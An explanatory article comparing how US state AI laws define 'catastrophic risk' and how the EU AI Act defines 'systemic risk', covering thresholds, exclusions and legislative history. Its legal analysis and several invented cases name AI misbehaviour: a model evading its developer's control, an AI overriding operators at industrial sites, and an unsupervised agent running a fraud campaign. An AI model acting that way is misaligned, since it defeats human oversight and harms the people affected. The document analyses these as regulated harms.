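# Catastrophic Risk and Systemic Risk in AI Regulation: How Laws Classify Large-Scale Harm

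## What "catastrophic" and "systemic" mean, and where the terms come from

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have special rules for large-scale harm, but they use two terms for it. US state legislatures regulate "catastrophic" risks, a term from disaster planning, while the European Union regulates "systemic" risks, a term from bank supervision. The choice of term largely determines which harms a developer must look for.

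A hypothetical blackout shows the difference. On a January night, a small group uses an AI model to find a flaw in the control software of a regional electricity grid, writes an attack with the model's help and shuts the grid down. Four million people lose power for five days. Seventy of them die, mostly of cold or because medical equipment at home stops working, and burst pipes and wrecked machinery cost $2 billion. An official would call this a catastrophe because of the number of deaths and the amount of damage. The blackout may also be called systemic because the harm spreads to other services and places. Water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries, card payments fail, and hospitals in the next region, which still has power, run short of supplies because the warehouse that serves them has none.

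An event can also fit one description and not the other. An explosion at a chemical plant could kill two hundred people but have no wider effects. A fault in a payment network might delay wages and fuel deliveries across a continent, even if it injures nobody.

### Risk, and four properties of a harm

Both words qualify "risk", which has a fairly settled meaning. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way and distinguishes it from a hazard, which is any event or activity that could cause harm. An attack on the grid is a hazard, and the risk combines the chance of such an attack with the deaths and damage it would cause.

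A common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If the attack has a one in 100 chance of happening each year and would kill 70 people, the expected toll is 0.7 deaths a year. An engineered pandemic with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, although it will almost certainly not happen in any given year. The AI Act does not prescribe multiplication, and many people would give the worst outcomes more weight than multiplication does. The terms "catastrophic" and "systemic" describe the harm that would occur, not how likely it is.

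Severity has several components, and four of them cause most of the confusion: size, speed, reversibility and spread. Size is how many people are harmed and how badly, or how much the harm costs. Speed is how soon the harm follows the first failure, which determines how long anyone has to intervene. In the grid attack, they have minutes. Reversibility is whether people can put things back as they were. Engineers restore the power in five days and insurers pay for the pipes, but nobody can reverse the seventy deaths. Spread is the movement of harm to people or firms that the original failure didn't directly affect, through a connection such as a shared supplier or an unpaid debt.

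In everyday use, "catastrophic" suggests something large and sudden, and "systemic" something that spreads, but writers use both words to mean more than that. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, collected definitions of systemic risk from complexity science, nuclear safety and finance and identified four recurring features: large scale, possible irreversibility, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual injuries, and complex connections that let failures cascade. Scale and irreversibility could also be part of a definition of catastrophe. Speed is not on the list, which is reasonable because harm can take years to spread through a system.

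### "Catastrophic": from disaster planning

In American law, "catastrophic" describes a disaster that overwhelms local services. Congress defined the word, along with two related terms for larger-scale harm, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Act appears in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), in the same chapter as the emergency-management reforms that followed Hurricane Katrina.

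A "catastrophic incident", the smallest in scale of the three, is a natural or man-made disaster that causes "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", mass evacuations, or disruption that severely affects things such as infrastructure, the economy, government functions or "national morale" in an area. A "global catastrophic risk" is a risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. An "existential risk" is the potential for human extinction. Extinction is a fairly clear threshold, but Congress gave no figures for the other two terms, so someone has to judge what is extraordinary and what sets civilization back.

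Under the 2022 Act, the invented blackout would very likely count as a catastrophic incident but fall far short of a global catastrophic risk. The distinction matters because much writing about AI uses "catastrophic" for threats to civilization, while the US state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. That threshold is at the lowest level of the 2022 Act's scale, equivalent to a bad regional disaster. The state definition is stricter than the federal one in one respect, because it requires deaths, serious injuries or property damage, while a federal catastrophic incident can consist of disruption alone.

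The 2022 Act also uses the word "systemic". It defines a further term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", as threats that could lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or to significant harm to civilization. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Congress had therefore used "catastrophic" and "systemic" together before the states wrote their AI laws.

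The Act assigns duties to government officials, not companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with more than a dozen departments and agencies, and report to Congress every ten years. Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the first assessment has been published. State legislators put "catastrophic," a planning term, to a new use when they attached it to duties for AI developers.

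### "Systemic": from bank supervision

In finance, systemic risk includes the danger that one bank's failure will cause others to fail. According to Hacker and colleagues, interest in this kind of contagion grew after the Great Depression, economists formalized the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and it entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. In one of the most cited definitions, the economists Kaufman and Scott describe systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than in a single component.

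In April 2009, during the financial crisis that began in 2007, the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, asked for guidance on how to tell whether a bank, market or financial instrument was systemically important. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). The paper defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from "an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning production, jobs and spending outside finance.

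Under this definition, a collapse in house prices that stops households from spending is not systemic by itself, even if it badly damages the economy. It becomes systemic only if it also impairs a financial service, for instance because weakened banks cut their lending. Trouble that stays inside the financial system does not qualify either. An event can qualify even if its effect on the real economy takes a long time to appear. The underlying problem is one of incentives, because a bank weighs its own risks against its own returns and has little reason to consider what its failure would do to everyone else.

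IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed judging an institution's systemic importance by its size, its substitutability (whether others could provide the same service if it failed) and its interconnectedness. A small clearing house, which settles trades between other firms, can matter more than a large lender because nobody can replace it quickly, and a group of small firms can be "collectively significant" if they all get into trouble at the same time. The staff were wary of sharply dividing systemic from non-systemic firms. They argued that importance comes in degrees and changes with the state of the economy, so a sharp division would miss some threats, and that firms would be tempted to game very specific criteria.

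Writers on AI policy still start from this definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, uses it to decide what counts as a duty to assess systemic AI risk. The comparison also covers dependence on a few suppliers of models or computing power, a concern much like the one about clearing houses. Such dependence is included if the risk meets three conditions, including that it could impair all or part of a sector, with serious consequences for the real economy, and that it arises from general-purpose AI and not from market structure at large.

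### Three uses of "systemic" today

In finance, "systemic" still means contagion with consequences outside finance. The word has since gained two other meanings in relation to AI, which are nearly opposite to each other.

EU lawmakers adopted the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, affect the EU market and can spread at scale. Systemic risk in finance also involves harm that spreads, but tying the term to what a single model can do is new. Hacker and colleagues object to this because decades of research on systemic risk in finance looked at how components interact, and much less at the properties of any one component.

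The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by the way the harm comes about:

- Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
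- Malfunctions cover reliability problems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

Employers may need fewer junior writers, and people who rely on AI tools may get worse at critical thinking, without any attack or software failure. Such harms come from millions of ordinary decisions to use a product that works. The report's glossary accordingly traces systemic risks to changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The EU definition requires systemic risk to come from capabilities, a conflict the report notes in two places. The report's list of systemic risks is short partly because the 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

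The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon is classified differently depending on which meaning of "systemic" is used. In the EU it is a central case of systemic risk. Every company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for showing compliance with the AI Act, must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) places these risks at the core of what the legislators had in mind. Bengio and colleagues classify the same risk as malicious use, because a person with bad intentions brings it about. It is not systemic in their sense, however many people the weapon might kill or however far the disease might spread. Bank supervisors do not deal with weapons, but for them a pandemic that froze lending could well be a systemic event, since the 2009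 definition includes shocks that start outside the financial system.

The Code and the Safety Report differ on the grid attack in much the same way. Cyber offence is on the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess, while the Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use. The reverse is true of job losses, which come first in the Safety Report's systemic category but are not on the Code's list. Under the AI Act itself, one could at best argue that job losses are a harm to society as a whole.

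Some authors use the two words almost interchangeably. *Catastrophic Liability: Managing Systemic Risks in Frontier AI Development* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses both in its title and refers to systemic risks "to humanity", which would be global catastrophic risks in the terms of the 2022 Act.

### Models, thresholds and "high-risk" systems

The systemic-risk rules in the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks competently and which other companies can build into many products. The model is the trained program; an AI system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat interface. The boundary of "general-purpose" is unclear. ESM3 is a model that works with proteins, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* finds the Act ambiguous about biological models, which might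 fall outside the systemic-risk rules because they are not general enough, even when they bear directly on biological risk. Bengio and colleagues, who are not bound by the Act's wording, count models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose.

US state legislators regulate frontier models instead. These are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold, which refers to the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) performed during training, not to the speed of the computers. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the EU presumes that models above it have the high-impact capabilities on which systemic risk depends. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would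 reach the EU threshold in under twelve days and the American one in about four months.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it, and nobody has to agree first on what a dangerous capability looks like. But it is a proxy, and the 2009 warning about sharp lines seems to apply fairly strongly to AI. Hacker and colleagues point out that compute can miss smaller AI systems deep inside critical infrastructure while catching very large models that few institutions rely on. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach, and it can designate such a model by decision.

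The EU also has a category called "high-risk" AI systems, which is easy to confuse with systemic risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to check, or because it has one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. In its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission tells providers to begin with the purpose they intend for the system, so the same software can be high-risk in one product but not in another.

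Kierans and colleagues give the example of software that screens job candidates. It is high-risk because of what employers use it for, even if only one firm uses it on a few dozen applicants and no failure could be catastrophic. The foundation model underneath may carry systemic risk whether or not anyone uses it for hiring. The rules for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

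In the invented blackout, both labels could apply, but to different pieces of software. An AI system that keeps the grid's load within safe limits might well be high-risk, because electricity supply is critical infrastructure and people's safety depends on the system. The model that helped the attackers is a candidate for the systemic-risk rules, and would have been even if they had never attacked the grid.

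## How US state laws define a catastrophic risk

Three US states have laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and they now share one definition. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (commonly called SB 53), in September 2025. New York amended its law to match in March 2026, and Illinois enacted a near copy, SB 315, in July. The exact wording matters because most of a developer's duties under these laws, such as publishing a safety framework, concern only catastrophic risks.

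In SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that what a developer does with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

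- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk of a blackout like the invented one would probably not be a catastrophic risk under California law. Either the 70 deaths or the $2 billion in damage would meet the threshold for harm. But a small group of people planned the attack with a model's help, and the law's list includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

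### The definition, element by element

The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. For likelihood, it requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and neither word is in the Act's list of defined terms. On an ordinary reading, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could anticipate it, and material if it is more than negligible. An engineered pandemic would far exceed the casualty threshold, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a one in 10,000 chance of one each year is material. The developer makes that judgement first, because the Act leaves developers to set their own thresholds and assess their own models.

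The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so covering development, storage and use extends the definition to models that nobody outside the company can use yet. For example, thieves might copy a stored model, or a company might lose control of an unreleased model while using it for its own research.

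The model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm. A developer whose model taught people how to release a pathogen can't escape the definition by arguing that those people caused the deaths. The Act also leaves open how much help is material.

The casualty figure seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so thirty deaths and twenty-five serious injuries would be enough, while exactly fifty deaths would not. "Property" includes intangible property, which should cover stolen money and data. After a late amendment, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators. A stock-market crash after an AI incident therefore adds nothing to the total. It is less clear whether lost wages and sales count as property damage, such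 as the week's income a restaurant loses in a five-day blackout.

The harm must also come from a single incident, so deaths from several incidents cannot be combined to reach 50, nor losses to reach $1 billion. The Act does not define an incident, but the rule seems to concern the source of the harm more than its timing. For example, an outbreak can kill people over three months and still arise from one release.

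The listed kinds of conduct differ in how much human involvement they allow. Helping people with weapons is enough, but a model has to carry out a cyberattack or one of the named crimes more or less alone. The list therefore covers a model that coaches a terrorist through making nerve gas, but not one that coaches the same terrorist through a cyberattack on a hospital network. Escape from control doesn't have to involve a crime, only an incident in which the model evades its developer or user and enough harm follows.

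The definition has three exclusions, including one for lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably keeps states from regulating military and intelligence uses. Another excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little because the definition already requires material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

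The exclusion for public information has more effect. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already public, but not a competitor's chatbot. The reasoning resembles that of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025. The report recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly committee quotes this recommendation and adds that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making a new one.

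### How legislators arrived at the wording

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It used the term "critical harm", which Inside Global Tech summarizes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage that a model caused or materially enabled. The bill covered harm from CBRN weapons, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducted or gave instructions for, and from unsupervised acts by the model that would be crimes if a person committed them, along with other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, harm from weapons counted only if it involved mass casualties.

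Because that last clause left the list open and the bill put no number on "mass casualties", a developer could not have worked out in advance every harm it had to guard against. The bill would very likely have covered the hypothetical blackout, though, because a power grid is critical infrastructure and $2 billion is four times its damage threshold.

An early draft of SB 1047 also contained a version of the marginal-risk test. It concerned "hazardous capabilities", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as those enabling harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This test applied to every harm, whereas SB 53 has a narrower exclusion for information that anyone can find.

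Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting more to which models it covered than to its list of harms. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He also wanted rules based on stronger evidence, and he commissioned the working group to provide it.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, Wiener's next bill, set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the high threshold because it would capture "only the most dire situations". The committee's own amendments then lowered the casualty figure to 50. The committee explained its changes on audits, revenue and reporting at length, but the new casualty figure appears in the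 marked-up text without explanation.

Nearly every other change between that draft and the final law narrowed the definition. The July draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law counts only harm from "a single incident". The draft included models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have covered the blackout. The final law requires the model to carry out the attack itself, unsupervised. For other crimes, the final law replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and replaced a general reference to serious or violent felonies with named crimes. The final definition also depends on what the model does in the incident rather than what it has the capacity to do.

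In September the Assembly committee attributed the narrowing as a whole to opponents' concerns. But it kept its earlier explanation for listing cyberattacks, which emphasized a model's ability to write malicious code. Writing such code is a form of assistance, so the explanation fits the July draft better than the law.

New York started with broader wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, also used the term "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. An earlier Senate print of the bill used "limited" instead of "no meaningful", the same word that California later dropped. The act had no single-incident rule, and it covered any crime under the state's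 penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, a far wider class of crimes than California's.

However, the bill gave developers a protection that SB 53 lacks. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design or safety measures could have prevented it. This test is stricter than SB 53's "materially contribute". The sponsors may have been careful about assigning blame because the bill would have banned deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

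Lawmakers then agreed to replace much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and uses California's thresholds and the words "arising from a single incident".

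Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definition and its exclusions almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical", so the table puts the current laws in one row.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Kinds of conduct | Scope |
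|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised crimes | Open clause for harms of comparable severity |
| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level CBRN help; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; certain crimes with limited human intervention; evading control | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
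| New York RAISE Act before amendment (2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; unsupervised conduct that amounts to any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No single-incident rule; conditions on harm that another person inflicts |
| SB 53 as enacted (2025), RAISE Act as amended (2026), Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level CBRN help; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | One incident; exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and immaterial contribution |

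### Four invented cases

The definition concerns risks, not past events, so the test in each case is whether a developer that could foresee the event would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk.

Suppose first that two people with no laboratory training use a frontier model to grow and release a pathogen, and sixty people die. The death toll is high enough, the deaths arise from one release, and biological weapons are on the list. The risk is catastrophic if the model solved problems that would otherwise have taken an expert, but the public-information exclusion applies if it repeated a protocol that anyone could find in a published paper. The same outbreak would not have met the threshold in the original RAISE Act unless at least forty more people had become seriously ill, or at least forty-one more under the July 2025 draft.

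Suppose that a frontier model running equipment at industrial sites overrides its operators ten times in one year, each time at a different site, and each time causes an accident that kills ten people. Evading a user's control is on the list, but the risk is not catastrophic, because the deaths must come from a single incident and no one accident comes near the threshold. The developer would still have to report the deaths, because these laws set a separate, lower threshold for reporting incidents. Under the original RAISE Act, the deaths could have been added together to reach exactly the 100 it required, but it would still have been unclear whether the model's conduct amounted to a crime such as reckless killing. If one faulty update had caused all ten accidents on the same afternoon, a lawyer could argue that they were a single incident even under the current wording.

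The fraud case is the closest of the four. A criminal starts an AI agent, tells it to raise money and never looks at it again. Over six weeks the agent poses as a pension fund and persuades 40,000 people to transfer an average of $30,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion. Nobody supervised the agent, and taking money through a lie is theft by false pretense, which the California and Illinois texts name. (Davis Wright Tremaine's summary uses the broader word "fraud".) It is less clear whether a six-week campaign is a single incident. One agent carried out one plan with one deception, which suggests that it is. But there were 40,000 separate thefts, and legislators deleted the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fitted this campaign exactly. A court that gave weight to the deletion would probably decide that the campaign doesn't qualify.

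Finally, suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a frontier model. The tool rates some groups of borrowers as riskier than their records justify, and over five years those borrowers overpay $3 billion in interest. This loss falls outside the closed list, however large it is, because the bank's staff supervise the tool, nobody has lost control of it, and charging an unfair rate is not one of the named crimes. Other laws may well apply. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

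### Why the definition is narrow, and who objects

This definition can cover one incident and exclude another that does more harm, such as one that kills a hundred people rather than sixty, or causes a loss of $3 billion rather than $1.2 billion. That seems arbitrary as a way to rank harms by size, but it makes more sense if the aim is to give companies a list to check a model against before they release it.

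A single incident has a date, a place and a countable number of victims. If the laws counted small harms together, a developer would have to track its model's effects across millions of users for years and work out how much it contributed to each one. The closed list of harms also makes the definition easier to apply, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen or can break into a network unaided. No comparable test exists for whether a model will make lending less fair across an economy.

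Companies were already running such tests when California wrote its law. In July 2025 the Assembly committee quoted a Google document on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. It also quoted a document in which OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee wanted companies to disclose such thresholds so that outside experts could repeat the tests. One reason Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave for supporting SB 53 was that the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said of his bill before it was amended, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised", according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

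Few firms fall under these laws, mainly because of the thresholds for developers. The compute threshold for frontier models rules out most companies, and the heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds these thresholds materially identical in the three states, so a developer covered in one state will almost always be covered in the others. The closed list makes it easier to justify regulating so few companies. In the Assembly committee's view, everything on the list would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. Biased lending doesn't require a frontier model, or even AI, so if it were on the list, there would be little reason to regulate only the largest developers.

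Business groups objected mainly to this focus on large companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill in its existing form and had their own interests to protect, argued that small developers can also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general properties, such as its size, for the same reason and with the same example. Some of the evidence that the Assembly committee presented also supports this argument. To show the danger of chemical weapons, the committee described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system and obtained 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. That system was far too small and specialized to be a frontier model. The Legislature acknowledged in its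 findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

The trade groups also asked for a clear statement that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted exclusions include no such statement, so it is unclear how far a developer must foresee what others will do to its model.

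Another objection is that the list leaves out large harms that legislators knew about. The committee's analysis describes propaganda at scale, the concentration of the industry in a few companies, and the risk that one flaw could cause failures across hospitals and banks that rely on the same few models. It also calls the possible implications for jobs, inequality and democracy "profound". None of these is on the list, and propaganda is perhaps the most striking omission. The marginal risk test does not fully explain the choice, because the committee cites studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people, and the test is meant to identify that kind of added danger. A better explanation seems to be that these harms are difficult to count. It is hard to say, for example, when a loss of public trust began, how many people it injured or which model was responsible.

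California has also made the definition of catastrophic risk harder to revisit than the rest of the Act's scope. The working group had advised the state to create ways of changing both its numerical thresholds and the measures they are based on. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but according to the text in AGORA, only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk". The review in Illinois is broader. From 2029 the emergency-management agency's annual report must include any updates to the Act that the agency recommends, which could include a different casualty figure or a new kind of conduct.

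## How the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk

The EU's definition contains neither a closed list of harms nor any numbers. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, a systemic risk has three elements:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
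- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

The EU definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The ten industrial accidents that fell outside California's definition, with ten deaths at each site, could count together in the EU as harm to safety. Harm to fundamental rights can also be enough, even if no one dies or loses property. But the definition is narrower than it looks, mainly because the risk must be "specific" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.

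### "Specific to high-impact capabilities"

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the required level rises whenever better models appear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level isn't fixed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

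It is harder to say when a risk is specific to such capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings, which give different answers for a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks:

- The whole category of risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks would fail this test, because older models can provide some too, and so would disinformation and most other familiar dangers.
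- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks would pass if a frontier model made a successful attack much more likely, or much more damaging, than an older model would.
- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too. Almost any harm from generated text or images would pass.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the Act's test is the level of risk. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, which come in degrees, and according to its preamble, systemic risks increase with capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, also, only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities.

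This test resembles the marginal-risk reasoning behind California's exclusion for public information, but the baseline is different. A developer in California can't cite a competitor's chatbot to show that dangerous information was already available. In the EU, if a weaker model would create about the same risk, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, so it isn't systemic, however serious it is.

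### Market impact and the value chain

The reference to the EU market is odd in a definition that also covers health and fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues suggest that it may come from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national rules to support the internal market. A narrow reading would limit systemic risk to harms with economic effects. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading in which the market includes the laws and rights that structure it, so a serious violation of rights would itself count as a market impact. The wording partly supports this reading, because it describes a market impact "due to" harm to fundamental rights, but it still seems to require some market impact.

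The hypothetical blackout would fit both readings because it stops payments and deliveries. A campaign that persuaded millions of people to distrust an election result, at no cost to any business, might fit only the broader reading.

Spread along the value chain here means that every product companies build on a model may inherit its dangerous capabilities or flaws. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, in contrast to the horizontal spread of content among users that concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The blackout looks systemic because it spreads from the grid to water pumps and phone masts, but this is probably not the kind of spread the definition requires. The better argument for a systemic risk under the AI Act is that many products built on the same model could help other people attack other grids.

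### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but do not create duties of their own. Recital 110 first lists broad effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including misuse, loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

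Neither the definition nor the recital gives a casualty or damage figure. The closest they come is the recital's last example, a chain reaction that might harm a whole city, field of activity or community. A city can have fifty thousand people or ten million, so the example gives only a rough idea of scale. Without a figure, a developer can't check a forecast against a number as it can in California, but legislators also didn't have to exclude propaganda or discrimination, whose victims can't be counted.

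A harm listed in the recital must still meet the definition, and some of the examples fit it badly. The bank's credit-scoring tool from the previous section discriminates, and the recital mentions discrimination, but a much older model could have produced the same unfair rates. Hacker and colleagues still argue that large-scale discrimination qualifies. They find mixed evidence on whether bias grows with model size, and rely partly on the fact that companies use the most advanced models for more kinds of decisions.

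They are less confident about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Better models hallucinate less. A 2024 study they cite, by Chelli and colleagues, found a rate of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. The remaining errors may do more harm, because people are more likely to believe a fluent answer with plausible sources. If these errors don't do more harm, hallucinations fall outside the definition because the best models have improved, even though false content is one of the recital's examples.

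### An early attempt to fill in the definition

Before the Code of Practice was ready, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic work on what systemic risk from AI might include. It searched three databases for documents that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact". Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86 of 1,781 documents. From these, the paper drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources, such as opaque models, unclear responsibility and the cumulative effect of many uses of AI.

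Ten of the 13 categories appear in the table, beside the California definition and recital 110.

| Harm | In California's definition | In recital 110 | Category in the 2024 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Yes | Warfare |
| Cyberattacks | Only if the model acts unsupervised | Yes | Security |
| Loss of control over a model | Yes | Yes | Control |
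| Discrimination | No | Yes | Discrimination |
| False information and damage to democracy | No | Yes | Information; democracy |
| Violations of privacy and other rights | No | Yes | Fundamental rights |
| Job losses and inequality | No | Not by name, though it mentions economic security | Economy |
| Environmental damage | No | No | Environment |
| Concentration of power | No | No | Power |

The other three are failures of governance, irreversible changes to social structures and relationships, and harms to non-humans, including the creation of AI that can suffer.

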